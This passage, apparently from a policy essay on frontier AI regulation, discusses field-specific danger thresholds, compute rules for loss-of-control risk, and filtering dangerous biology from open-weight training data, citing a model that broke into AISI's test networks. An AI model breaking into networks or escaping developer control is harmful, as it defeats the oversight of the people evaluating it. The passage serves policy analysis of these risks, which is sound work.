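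Someone would also have to check the defences. An agency that tracks browser updates may know nothing about masks or DNA suppliers. Cybersecurity, health and cryptographic agencies could each report on their own field, and one body could be responsible for using those reports to make a decision about a model.

The line for loss of control needs to apply much earlier. Testing a finished model is too late if the danger arises during training or the first weeks of internal use. Compute is a poor guide to misuse, but a regulator can apply a compute threshold before training begins, so a rule that follows the frontier makes more sense for loss of control. That rule wouldn't be enough forever, because cheaper models could later have the same faults.

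Developers of closed models can already use safeguards and user vetting to set different limits for different fields on the same model, and they can correct their mistakes later. These limits don't address loss of control if the same underlying model is running in every case.

The developer of an open-weight model has to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest during training. Biology is the most promising field for this approach because much of the dangerous material is specialised. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and AISI removed such material from the training data of small language models. The models did as well as before on unrelated tasks and resisted extensive retraining on the missing subject. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, and the researchers didn't test the method on models close to frontier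 size.

Cyber skills are harder to remove. Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still broke into AISI's networks after Moonshot AI cut back its hacking data. Cryptographic skills may be even harder to remove. A model that can solve famous open problems in mathematics can presumably also look for weaknesses in codes, and no filter could remove that ability without damaging the model's mathematical ability.

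A government could set a separate line for each field, but publishing a model's weights is a single decision, so the strictest line would apply. If filtering dangerous biology out of the training data works for full-size models, a developer could publish a filtered model once cyber defences were ready, perhaps years before biological defences were.
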